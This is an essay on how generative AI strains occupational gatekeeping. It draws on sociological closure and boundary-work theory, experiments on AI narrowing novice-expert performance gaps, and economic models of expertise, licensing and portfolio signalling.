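# Gatekeeping of skill when AI lets novices match experts

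## What does it mean to gatekeep a skill?

Gatekeeping is deciding who may enter a field of work, or whose work counts as legitimate within it. Gatekeepers include medical boards, university examiners, prize juries, magazine editors, and the volunteers who choose which contributions go into a shared software project. Much of their judgment relies on inferring that whoever produced good work has the skill to produce it. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, weakens this inference because it brings beginners' output much closer to experts' on many tasks. This narrowing, or skill compression, has led occupations to argue over what their skill consists of.

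Suppose a volunteer in her first week at a tenants' advice office has to write to a landlord who is keeping a tenant's deposit. She describes the dispute to a chatbot, which produces a letter that cites the right rule and sets a deadline. The office's lawyer assumes a colleague wrote it and is about to sign it. When he learns how she made it, he tells her that it doesn't count as legal work.

His objection to her letter could mean several things. The letter may contain a mistake that neither of them noticed. She may be unable to answer the landlord's lawyer, or to recognise when the same letter would be a blunder for another tenant. The law where they work may allow only licensed people to give legal advice. Or he may dislike seeing someone do in a week what took him years to learn. Only the first objection is about the letter itself. The case is invented, but *Generative machine learning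 in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) uses legal advice as its example of professional work that lay people can now produce with generative machine learning.

### Closure, boundary-work and jurisdiction

Sociologists have studied lines like the lawyer's for a century, building on an idea from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Open and Closed Relationships*, a posthumous English translation, Weber (1947) called a social relationship closed when its rules exclude certain people, limit their participation or attach conditions to it. Members of an occupation apply this idea, known as occupational closure, when they limit entry to people they judge qualified. A medieval guild practised closure when it stopped taking new masters to protect the value of existing masterships.

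Two details in Weber matter for AI. First, the same group can open and close as its interests change. Guilds sought members when numbers gave them security and restricted membership when they had a monopoly to protect. Second, closure comes in degrees. Weber's conditions range from qualifying tests and probation to buying a share, election by existing members and birth. So a rule against AI-assisted work can be a form of closure even if it only adds a condition and bans nobody.

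*Symbolic closure* (Tholen, 2016) describes a distinction that the British sociologist Frank Parkin drew in the 1970s between exclusion and usurpation. A group excludes when it shuts out those below it, and usurps when it tries to take a share of what the group above it holds. Doctors who resist letting nurses prescribe drugs are excluding, and nurses who campaign for the right are usurping. The volunteer with the chatbot is an unusual usurper because she has joined no campaign and may not know that there is anything to usurp.

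Closure is about who gets in, and the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied the arguments people make while keeping others out. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) uses the term boundary-work for scientists' habit of selecting certain features of science, such as its methods or values, to mark other activities as non-science. The term now applies to any group that separates its own legitimate practice from that of outsiders in this way.

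Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist and public lecturer in Victorian England who wanted money and university places for science. He competed for public esteem with the Church and with engineers and mechanics. Against the Church, he described science as empirical and practically useful. Engineers and mechanics could also claim usefulness, having built the steam engines and telegraphs, so against them he described science as theoretical, pure, and valuable as culture. He treated brewers the same way in an 1876 lecture, granting that they had learned to make beer but arguing that experience had taught them only "the conditions, not the reasons, of success", so they could not explain why a batch went sour. The lawyer's complaint about the volunteer is nearly the same, that her product is fine but she doesn't understand it.

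Gieryn did not think Tyndall was a cynic, because science really is both pure and applied, and Tyndall chose whichever true description helped him against the rival he faced. Similarly, when members of an occupation switch from citing the quality of their work to citing the understanding behind it, the change is a sign that a rival has appeared, but the new argument may or may not be correct.

Gieryn found that groups do boundary-work for three reasons: to expand into territory that others claim, to monopolise authority by labelling rivals inside the field as "pseudo" or "amateur", and to keep outsiders from regulating them. Disputes over AI-assisted work mostly resemble the monopolising kind, since the newcomer offers the same sort of product and asks for the same recognition.

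Andrew Abbott, another American sociologist, shifted attention from single groups to the contest between them. *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986) explained the different development of the American and English legal professions mainly by competition between professions for control of work. *The System of Professions* (1988) extended this idea into a general theory. A profession holds a jurisdiction, an accepted claim over a kind of problem, and neighbouring professions try to take it. Social workers and psychiatrists, for instance, fought over who had the right to treat the mentally ill.

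In Abbott's view, abstract knowledge wins such contests. Any occupation can obtain a licence, as beauticians have, or write a code of ethics, as estate agents have. Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes Abbott's argument that only a system of abstractions lets a profession redefine its problems, "defend them from interlopers", and seize new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism and hyperactivity in children.

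Abbott also split professional work into diagnosis (what kind of problem is this?), inference (what follows, when the case is not routine?) and treatment (what should be done?). In the advice office, the chatbot's letter is treatment. If the lawyer follows the pattern Abbott described, he will give up the letter but keep the diagnosis, arguing that anyone can draft and that the skill lies in knowing whether this tenant should write at all. How long he can defend that position depends on how well the software diagnoses. Faulconbridge and colleagues regard generative AI as a departure from earlier office software because it appears able to take part in interpreting and advising.

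### Four gates

Most gatekeeping of skill happens through law, credentials, peer acceptance and reputation. These differ in who excludes people and in what the excluded people lose.

A licence gatekeeps a skill by law, so practising medicine without one is an offence. A certificate is only an endorsement of its holder, so a bookkeeper without one may still work for anyone willing to hire her. People use the two words loosely, which causes much of the confusion about gatekeeping. In the early 1900s, American licensing laws mainly covered high-skilled professionals such as physicians and dentists, but by the 1950s they had spread to electricians, estate agents and cosmetologists. In 2022, 21.7 percent of employed Americans held a licence, about twice the share in unions, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

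In Britain, around one worker in five needs government permission to work, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Conspiracy Against the Public* (2017). The institute favours free markets and wants less licensing, but its ranking of the alternatives is useful whatever one's politics. From most to least restrictive, it lists licensing, registration (where practitioners enter their names on an official list), state certification, and accreditation by private bodies.

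The credential gate consists of degrees and certificates, and employers do most of the gatekeeping. In the passage from *Economy and Society* reproduced in New Learning Online's *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, Weber argued that the diploma had taken over the role that proof of noble ancestry once played in access to office. He thought the demand for more examinations came from a wish to limit the number of candidates and had little to do with any "thirst for education". By Tholen's account, Randall Collins, an American sociologist in the same tradition, went further and held that managers and professionals learn their skills on the job and that schooling adds little to them. Mainstream economists reply that employers pay graduates more because the work now requires more advanced skills. The graduate pay premium is consistent with both explanations, since a degree that taught nothing but kept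 rivals out would also raise pay.

Editors, juries and software maintainers control peer acceptance when they decide which articles to publish, which work wins a prize and which contributions a project takes in. The law doesn't enforce these decisions, and a rejected person can try elsewhere, but peers who act together can leave that person few alternatives. Gieryn describes how this happened in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh to the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. The university denied their leader, George Combe, its chair of Logic. The Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely admitted their questions, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused Combe a section. Physiological psychologists later adopted some useful phrenological ideas but did not accept Combe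 himself.

The last gate is reputation, which no single person controls. Colleagues disparage someone's work, clients hear about it, and commissions stop. There is nobody to appeal to, and since the stigma attaches to the person, one suspect piece can discredit the rest. Reputation can also conflict with the other gates. Combe told audiences to observe nature and judge for themselves, and he kept his popular standing as a scientist until at least 1820, years after the *Edinburgh Review* had called phrenology "trash". The anatomists answered that only trained people could judge. Much of the current dispute over AI-assisted work repeats that argument, with readers and customers in place of Combe's audiences.

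The number of these gates varies by trade. Surgeons face all four, while novelists need no licence or degree and face only peers and reputation. Novelists who want to keep AI out therefore have far weaker means of doing so than surgeons do.

### Protecting the public or protecting insiders

Any restriction on who may practice a skill can be interpreted in two ways. The protective interpretation is that it keeps bad work away from people who cannot judge it for themselves. For example, a patient cannot assess a surgeon beforehand and may not get a second chance to choose. The insider interpretation is that it limits competition for people who already have the work, so that their prices and status stay high.

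Weber listed concern for quality and concern for scarce opportunities among the motives for closure, and added that the first usually comes mixed with the second. A surgeons' association, for example, can sincerely want both safe operations and high fees. If Weber is right, as he seems to be, asking what gatekeepers really want is mostly a waste of time, and it is easier to establish what effects a gate has.

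The most direct evidence is what happens to the people who use the work. Researchers can compare work by people the gate would admit with work by people it would turn away, and see whether the second group's work serves users worse. Economists do something similar with licences by comparing American states that license an occupation with states that don't. For writing or pictures, judges can rate pieces without knowing who made them or how. But blind judging ignores some buyers' wish for work made by a person, and it catches only the faults that judges can see in the piece.

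It also helps to look at who a rule applies to. If undisclosed AI use is dangerous, it is also dangerous when a partner in the firm does it. A rule that binds newcomers and exempts established members, or a new test that existing members never have to sit, fits the insider reading much better. So does a requirement with no clear connection to the harm its defenders name. If a lawyer objects that the volunteer could not handle a reply, anyone can check by giving her one. If she copes and he still refuses the letter, he was objecting to something else.

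The case for seeing gatekeeping as customer protection is weaker where buyers can tell good from bad at a glance and a bad purchase does them little harm. It is strongest where faults stay hidden for years, as in a bridge or a contract.

Evidence on whether gatekeeping raises insiders' pay is mixed. Bol and Weeden (2013), in *Occupational Closure and Wage Inequality in Germany and the United Kingdom*, found that closure raised average occupational wages in both countries, with especially strong effects from vocational credentials and unions. Brookings, in *How occupational licensing matters for wages and careers*, finds that licensed workers tend to earn more than similar workers without a licence, while customers pay higher prices. But the sociology blog Work in Progress, in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages* (2017), reported research in which licensing did not affect wages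 and widened access to the occupation. One plausible reason for the wider access is that a published list of requirements can be easier to get past than an unwritten rule about knowing the right people. The same article linked licensing to a wider pay gap between men and women.

Even a clear wage gain does not show that a licence serves insiders rather than users, because better work also earns higher pay. Higher pay for insiders with no improvement for users is stronger evidence. Where users do benefit, the licence may still be stricter than necessary, so the next question is whether a certificate would have worked as well.

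### Why AI strains all four gates

Nobody can inspect a skill directly, so gatekeepers judge by a proxy, usually finished work or time served. Licensing boards rely on examinations and supervised hours, universities on essays and years of enrolment, and editors and software maintainers on the submitted manuscript or code. Reputations are built on accumulated finished work. Each proxy was useful as a signal, in the economist's sense, because people without the skill found it hard to produce. AI lets them produce finished work easily, and it is more slowly making time served less reliable. Faulconbridge and colleagues point out that early uses of AI most directly affect the typical tasks of junior professionals, and trainees have traditionally learned by mastering such tasks, so a trainee may put in the years without getting the practice they used to guarantee. Gatekeepers who still want to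 know what a person can do are left with watching people work, questioning them afterwards, or asking them to declare which tools they used. Watching and questioning take far more of an expert's time than reading a finished piece, and a declaration is reliable only if the person making it is honest.

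## How close does AI bring novices to experts?

On short office tasks that need no special knowledge, AI closes most of the gap between weaker and stronger workers. It closes less of the gap when people work far outside their own field, and it can make them do worse when it makes mistakes they cannot spot. Finished work has therefore become a less reliable way for gatekeepers to judge skill, especially on short, general office tasks.

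### Measuring the gap

The best-known evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a business software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, followed each customer's chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 percent more, while the most skilled and experienced got slightly faster and their work got slightly worse.

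Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that agents with two months in the job and the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months and no assistant. They attribute this to the software learning the best agents' habits and spreading them to everyone else. Consistent with this, low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones in their chats.

A 30 percent gain sounds large, but it doesn't tell us how much of the gap closed, because that depends on how far behind the novices started. Suppose that experienced agents resolve three issues an hour with or without AI. Novices who start at two an hour and gain 30 percent reach 2.6, so a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.4. Novices who start at one an hour reach only 1.3, and a gap of 2 shrinks to 1.7. A better measure is the share of the gap that closes:

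share of the gap closed = 1 − (gap with AI ÷ gap without AI)

On this measure, 0 means that AI left the gap unchanged, and 1 means that the novices caught up. A result above 1 means that they overtook the experts, and one below 0 means that the experts pulled further ahead. The novices who started at two closed 60 percent of their gap, and those who started at one closed 15 percent.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, measured both gaps directly. They recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. Of these, 520 had finished high school and completed less than half of a further degree, if any, and 654 had completed more than half of one. Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, with a report attached, and had to reply with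 a diagnosis and a solution. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group an assistant that used GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model.

The scores are in standard deviations, which measure differences relative to the usual spread of scores. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 and the more educated group's by 0.834, which cut the gap by about 75 percent, to 0.139. The remaining gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

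That figure compares people who all had AI, but a gatekeeper may have to compare people who used it with people who didn't. Relative to less educated people without AI, less educated people with AI scored 1.242 standard deviations higher, and more educated people without AI scored 0.548 higher. Anyone ranking the emails by quality would, on average, have put the less educated writers with AI ahead of the more educated writers without it. The lawyer in the tenants' advice office was in a similar position when he mistook the volunteer's letter for a colleague's.

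The researchers then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the email they had just written. Participants had to explain the root cause of the problem to their boss, who had not yet read the email, and answer two multiple-choice questions that tested whether they had understood and remembered the report. Less educated people who had used AI did 0.171 standard deviations better than those who had not, so using the assistant had not harmed their understanding of the case. But they still scored 0.200 standard deviations below the more educated AI users. The test came straight after the task and covered the same case, so it shows that people could explain their own email but not whether they could write the next one alone.

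The setting also favoured AI, because the report contained everything people needed and nobody had to know anything about cafeterias. The more educated group were also not experts in this kind of problem. The result is good evidence that AI can make up for weaker general skills in reading, reasoning and writing, but it doesn't show whether AI can make up for years of practice in a particular trade.

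### Gaps that close from the top

A gap can also close because the better workers get worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, with 5,940 customer-service agents who had less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access to the assistant sped up the work and raised customer ratings slightly, by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. It had no detectable effect on how many customers came back with the same issue within three days, which is how the company judges whether an agent solved the problem.

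The weakest agents gained the most, as in the American study. The top fifth, ranked by their earlier customer ratings, got lower ratings than before, and more of their customers came back with the same issue. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly.

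The formula cannot distinguish novices catching up from experts getting worse. If novices stay where they are and experts fall halfway towards them, the formula gives a gap that is half closed, even though novices serve customers no better than before and experts serve them worse. So a claim that AI has levelled a field needs both groups' scores as well as the gap between them. In the Argentine experiment both groups improved, which makes its 75 percent more persuasive than the same figure from a workplace where the experts had got worse. Alibaba's top agents were only the best of its recent hires, and neither the company nor the researchers tested how the assistant affects people with ten years' practice.

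### Distance from one's own field

Most of these workers were doing their own jobs, but much of the worry about gatekeeping concerns people who use AI to do somebody else's. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested this at IG, a British online trading company. They compared three groups of staff on producing articles about investing for the company's website: 12 web analysts who did this work regularly, 26 marketing specialists from a neighbouring field, and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists, whose work had nothing to do with writing for customers. Some participants had the company's AI tools and others worked without them.

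The participants first planned an article and then wrote it. Without AI, the web analysts planned much better than the other groups, but with AI that advantage disappeared. In *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, Rand (2026) reports average grades for the plans of 4.12 out of five for the web analysts, 4.18 for marketing and 4.05 for technology. When writing the article with AI, marketing staff averaged 3.92, almost the same as the analysts' 3.96, but the technologists averaged only 3.42, about 13 percent lower. Every group saved time, and writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without it.

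*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) uses the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI stops closing the gap between novices and experts. It explains the wall by knowledge distance, meaning how far a person's own training lies from the task. Marketing staff could tell what was good about the AI's draft of an article, but technologists treated it like technical documentation. They cut the marketing language, made the text too short for search engines to favour, and deleted the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" The technologists were competent and knew how to use the software, but their edits made the articles worse.

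This is a small study, and its finding of parity with web analysts rests on only twelve of them. IG's head of research supplied the scoring chart, so the grades measured how well an article fit the company's idea of a good one. But the mechanism is plausible and probably applies elsewhere. A novice can improve an AI's draft only if she can see what is wrong with it, and she is more likely to see that in a field close to her own. Gatekeepers will therefore face serious competition first from neighbouring occupations. For example, an experienced housing officer with a chatbot is perhaps a more likely rival to the lawyer than the volunteer in the advice office with the same chatbot.

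It also suggests that the wall will move. The experiment took place in 2024, but if the technologists did poorly because they spoiled a decent draft, better software would not have helped them unless they also learned to leave the draft alone.

### Mistakes that look like good work

A misspelled name in a letter does little harm because any reader can spot it. An AI's mistakes are more dangerous when the finished piece reads well but the reasoning is wrong. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested both situations with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They did the fieldwork in 2023 with GPT-4, then the most capable model available.

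About half the consultants did 18 tasks on launching a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 did this kind of work well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced answers that graders rated about a third higher. Those who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier exercise improved by 31 percent, and those in the top half by 11 percent, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). So AI narrowed the gap even among people an elite firm had already selected.

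The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted it in. Consultants working without AI chose the right brand 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for those who had AI and 60 percent for those who had AI and a short training in how to use it. The difference between the two AI groups is only weakly significant, so it is not strong evidence that the training did harm.

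Dell'Acqua and colleagues also asked graders to rate how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without telling them which brand was correct. On a ten-point scale, consultants without AI averaged 5.86, those with AI 6.90 and those with AI and training 7.33. AI made even the wrong recommendations more persuasive. A partner who judged these consultants by their memos, without redoing the analysis, would have preferred the group that made more mistakes.

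The researchers deliberately chose a case that GPT-4 failed, so the experiment does not measure how often consultants meet such cases, and a 2026 model might well solve this one. The finding about the consultants is less dated. They had no sign that this case was different from ones GPT-4 could solve, and many followed it to the wrong answer even though they were experts working in their own field, on a kind of case that their firm uses in job interviews.

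People in that experiment asked a chatbot for help. Newer software, known as an agent, carries out a whole job itself, including writing and running code. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while using a coding agent. The group had five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. The researchers classed eight of them as experts in data science and 12 as novices, based on their self-reported experience, so "novice" here includes some senior people.

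The task was a real assessment that the company had used in hiring data scientists. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, but the data did not record who had left. They had to construct a stand-in, for example by treating some pattern of behaviour as a sign of leaving. Working alone, the agent built the stand-in from the same columns it then used to make predictions, which is like predicting who is tall from a table of heights. The model looked over 90 percent accurate but had learned nothing about why people leave.

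Novices' reports were more complete than experts' by about 15 percentage points on average. Half of the novices delivered a working model with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. But experts did better when the researchers asked people to explain what they had made, scoring 51 percent on understanding compared with 22 percent for novices. Only one novice in ten could say which features the model used. Two designers submitted reports that met every requirement for completeness but couldn't answer any of the questions about them.

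Like the novices, the experts often could not defend their results. Of the 15 participants who got as far as a model, 11 had the circular error in their models, and none of them noticed it. The error affected 78 percent of the novices and 67 percent of the experts who got that far. Expertise helped the people who used it to question the agent's choices, but three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, and Ma and colleagues report that the experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent.

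A study of twenty people from one company cannot settle much. The participants also had 30 minutes for a task that job applicants had several days to do, and a short limit disadvantages anyone who stops to explore the data, as the experts tended to. Given a week, the experts might have finished, and some would probably have found the error. But the study does show a problem for gatekeepers. Someone reading only the reports would find the novices' more complete and would have to look hard to see that most of the models, from either group, were worthless.

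Such errors are hard to spot even without an agent involved. In a later exercise, Ma and colleagues gave the same people a flawed analysis to check without AI. Most noticed problems that the text stated openly, such as a decision to leave certain employees out, but almost nobody noticed problems that required comparing a claim with the numbers beside it. All 20 participants missed a place where the text discussed a negative relationship between two things but the figures showed practically none.

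### Advice and delegation

The support agents had an assistant that advised them, while the 20 professionals had one that did the job. A person who gets advice from AI reads each suggestion and decides whether to use it, so the result contains at least some of her judgment. When AI does the work, she may decide only whether to accept it. In the data science study, people who kept more of the decisions for themselves finished less of the report but understood it better. Both correlations were fairly strong, at −0.59 and 0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1. Making the decisions may have helped people understand the report, or people who already understood the subject may have found it easier to keep the decisions.

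People also seem to learn from AI advice. When technical faults took down the American company's assistant, support agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. Those who had followed its suggestions closely kept more of that speed than the others. This fits the Argentine follow-up, where AI users could explain their case at least as well as others. Both results come from people who still did at least some of the work themselves.

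Advice can turn into delegation without anyone deciding that it should. Alibaba's agents could rewrite every suggestion, but on an average day they sent the AI's words unchanged in about 22 percent of their chats and edited them first in 7 percent. Over the four weeks, the unchanged share rose steadily and the edited share hardly moved. The best agents in the American study also followed the assistant increasingly closely, although its suggestions made their work slightly worse.

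People can misjudge how much they delegate to AI. Before the data science task, participants rated how involved they expected to be, and the researchers compared these ratings with their actual involvement. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had predicted, and none was more involved. One senior designer had expected to lead the work and let the AI assist, but he sent the agent only two prompts, one with the task copied in and one asking whether the result met the requirements. Rules that rely on people declaring how they used AI can therefore get wrong answers even from honest people.

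### Where experts gain more

AI does not always help less skilled people more, and studies of programming have found results in both directions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reviews three field experiments at large firms in which an AI coding assistant increased the number of tasks developers finished, with the largest gains among less experienced developers. Cruces and colleagues put the average gain at 26 percent across 4,867 developers. They also describe a 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues, using data on more than 160,000 developers, in which experienced programmers received most of the gains and early-career programmers gained little.

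Both results may be right. A junior developer in a large firm often receives a task that someone senior has already defined, and the assistant helps her carry it out. Without that senior colleague, she has to decide what to build and whether the result is any good, which are the things she is worst at. Kenyan entrepreneurs faced a similar problem in a field experiment that Cruces and colleagues summarise. Nobody had defined the task for them, and they had to judge for themselves which advice from an AI business adviser suited their shop. The adviser had no significant effect on their revenue or profit on average, because owners who were already doing well gained and those doing badly lost.

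Another possibility is that using AI well is a skill of its own. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 university students, mostly engineers, spend three days teaching themselves how large language models work. One group could use only ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except large language models. The ChatGPT group did better on average in the exam that followed. The ability to write good prompts and check the answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Students who were weak at prompting and checking gained little or even did worse. Results were more even among novices who received a map of the topics with a suggested order of study.

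Students rated their own skill with AI in a survey before the experiment, and those who said they were good with ChatGPT may simply have been more interested in the exam's subject. Still, the result agrees with the Argentine experiment, where more educated people gave the assistant clearer and more structured instructions, which may be why they stayed slightly ahead. If directing AI becomes the scarce skill, some novices will outperform experts who direct it badly, while others will stay behind because they lack this new skill.

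### When AI alone matches the experts

All these experiments measure what people can do with AI, but by late 2026 it also makes sense to test what AI can do alone. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests AI systems on research taste, the judgment about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Many researchers would count this among the last skills a beginner acquires. The test has eight open-ended problems in AI research. The human or model taking it describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent runs it and reports back. Because everyone uses the same agent, programming skill makes little difference.

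Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the topic first. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the expert standard. The best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the quality of the experts' results with less than half the computing time, making it 2.3 times as efficient. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above the experts' efficiency. A run with the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary.

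GPT-4, which Boston Consulting Group's consultants used in 2023, scored 0.03 on the same measure, and the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. So people in the older experiments worked with much weaker software than a novice can use today.

The test included only problems with a fast, reliable way to score results. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring from two earlier models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though with so few problems that estimate is uncertain. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. None of the model or human expert submissions that the researchers classified contained a truly new idea.

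TasteVal included no novices, but it affects how to interpret a novice's success. If a beginner gave one of these problems to Opus 5.5 and submitted its answer, she would close more than the whole gap by the formula, although she had only passed the answer on. To measure her contribution, researchers need to subtract the score the AI gets alone from her score with AI. The result can be negative, as it probably was at IG for the technologists who spoiled a good draft. Bojinov, one of the researchers behind that study, told Charter, a publication about work, that in fields people don't understand, "we are just performing at the baseline of the model". The evidence on experts is no better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than AI alone, and worse than the best human decision-makers.

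A novice can still define the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the instructions for every task and did not test whether a model could choose a problem worth solving. In the advice office, the tenant tells her story to the volunteer, and the chatbot receives only what the volunteer types. If the volunteer does not realise that the date on the tenancy agreement matters and leaves it out, the letter may be excellent but address the wrong dispute.

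## What happens to the value of experience and credentials?

When AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, employers and clients have two reasons to pay less for experience and credentials. They may need skill less, because a cheaper person with AI can do the work. Or they may want skill as much as ever but be unable to tell who has it. Researchers have found signs of both on freelance marketplaces. In ordinary employment, American firms have cut back on hiring beginners for the jobs where AI is most useful, though economists dispute how much of the decline is due to AI.

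### Easy tasks and expert tasks

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their day on routines that computers would later take over. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock against records and worked out prices. By 2018 the two jobs had gone in opposite directions, according to estimates by the economists Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*:

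| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain the difference by which tasks computers left to people. In their model, every job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do all the ones that machines don't. Someone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, but not the other way round. Expertise therefore raises pay and also keeps people out of jobs whose hardest remaining task they can't do.

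Suppose tasks are ranked by difficulty from 0, which anyone can do, to 1. The hardest task in one job is at 0.4, and the hardest in another is at 0.8. Software then becomes able to do everything up to 0.5. The easier job no longer requires training, so anyone can take it, and its pay falls to that of other untrained work. The harder job still requires someone who can do tasks at 0.8. That worker leaves the tasks below 0.5 to the software and spends her day on the rest, so she produces and earns more. In the model, automation always raises total output, but it always makes somebody worse off.

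Inventory clerks' work became easier. Scanners and stock systems took over the calculations that had required training, leaving counting, weighing and shelving. More people could do those tasks, and their arrival pushed pay down. Accounting clerks no longer had to do the filing and arithmetic, which left them with the harder work of resolving discrepancies. People who had been good only at the routine part no longer qualified, and those who remained were paid more because their skill was scarcer.

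Autor and Thompson checked whether this held for 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. To avoid relying on their own opinion of each job, they measured expertise from official task descriptions, counting a task as more expert when its description used rare words from a specialised field. When the expertise needed for a job rose, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, and the reverse happened when it dropped. Separately, occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them.

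Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason that the number of accounting clerks fell. Each clerk may have become so productive that firms needed fewer of them to do all the bookkeeping they wanted. The data also end before generative AI, which can do tasks that earlier software couldn't because nobody knew how to write down the rules for them.

Whether AI automates the easy or the expert part of a job depends on who does the job. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson use programming as an example. AI that writes routine code gives a senior engineer more time for design, but it also automates the skill that got a junior engineer hired. It may therefore raise the senior engineer's pay and lower the junior's.

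### A reason to guard the gate

Experts whose tasks AI can do have a strong reason to want rules about who may do those tasks. Their expertise used to keep competitors out on its own, and once it no longer does, a licence or a professional ban can do so instead.

In Autor and Thompson's clearest example, software that can diagnose complex conditions could let nurse practitioners and physician assistants do work that now belongs to doctors. Patients in places without specialists would benefit and these workers would earn more, while doctors might earn less. But if the law still reserves diagnosis for doctors, they can use the software to see more patients without facing new competitors. Autor and Thompson expect that medical guilds "will surely try to block" the nurses and assistants. The lawyer in the tenants' advice office can likewise use the chatbot to write ten letters in the time one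 used to take, but only if the volunteer may not write them herself.

People already use ChatGPT for tasks outside their own occupations. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports on work-related ChatGPT messages that OpenAI researchers could match to a particular occupation's tasks. In 43.5 percent of them, the occupation wasn't the user's own. The messages don't show whether users completed the tasks, and many users may just have wanted to understand a professional's work.

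If the model is right, demands for new restrictions should come mainly from occupations where AI does the expert tasks. Accountants who lose only their data entry to AI have little to fear from newcomers, who still can't do the rest of the job. A doctor who stands to lose income may still be right that a nurse relying on software will miss a rare disease.

### When a good portfolio stops being evidence

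Experts can also lose out when employers can no longer recognise their skill, even if it is as valuable as ever. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how employers can identify skilled people without watching them work, by relying on a signal that only skilled people find worth producing.

Suppose that half the designers applying for a job are skilled, and that being taken for skilled is worth 40 to an applicant. Making a polished portfolio takes time and effort worth 10 to a skilled designer and 50 to an unskilled one. The skilled designer gains 30 by making a portfolio, while the unskilled designer would lose 10, so she doesn't make one. An employer who sees a portfolio can therefore conclude that its maker is skilled, even if he has no use for anything in it.

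AI then cuts the unskilled designer's cost to 12. She would now gain 28 from a portfolio, so she makes one, and so does everyone else. Employers can no longer use portfolios to tell designers apart, so they treat every applicant as average, which is worth 20. The skilled designer's gain falls from 30 to 10 and the unskilled designer's rises from nothing to 8, though neither's skill has changed. Both have to keep making portfolios because employers would assume that an applicant without one was unskilled. The portfolio used to work because it cost the skilled designer less than 40 and the unskilled designer more than 40, but now it costs both of them less.

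Employers might respond by demanding a portfolio three and a half times the size, which would cost the skilled designer 35 and the unskilled designer 42. The unskilled designer would give up again, so employers could tell the two apart, but the skilled designer would gain 5 instead of 30. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows in a more general model that AI can leave people worse off overall even when employers still identify the skilled perfectly, because the extra work of proving oneself can outweigh the time AI saves. AI companies can also profit from improving the help they give weaker users, since stronger users then buy more help to stay ahead. In the model in *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026), people can sell the work they produce with AI as well as show it to employers, so the cost of faking a signal depends on what the work would sell for.

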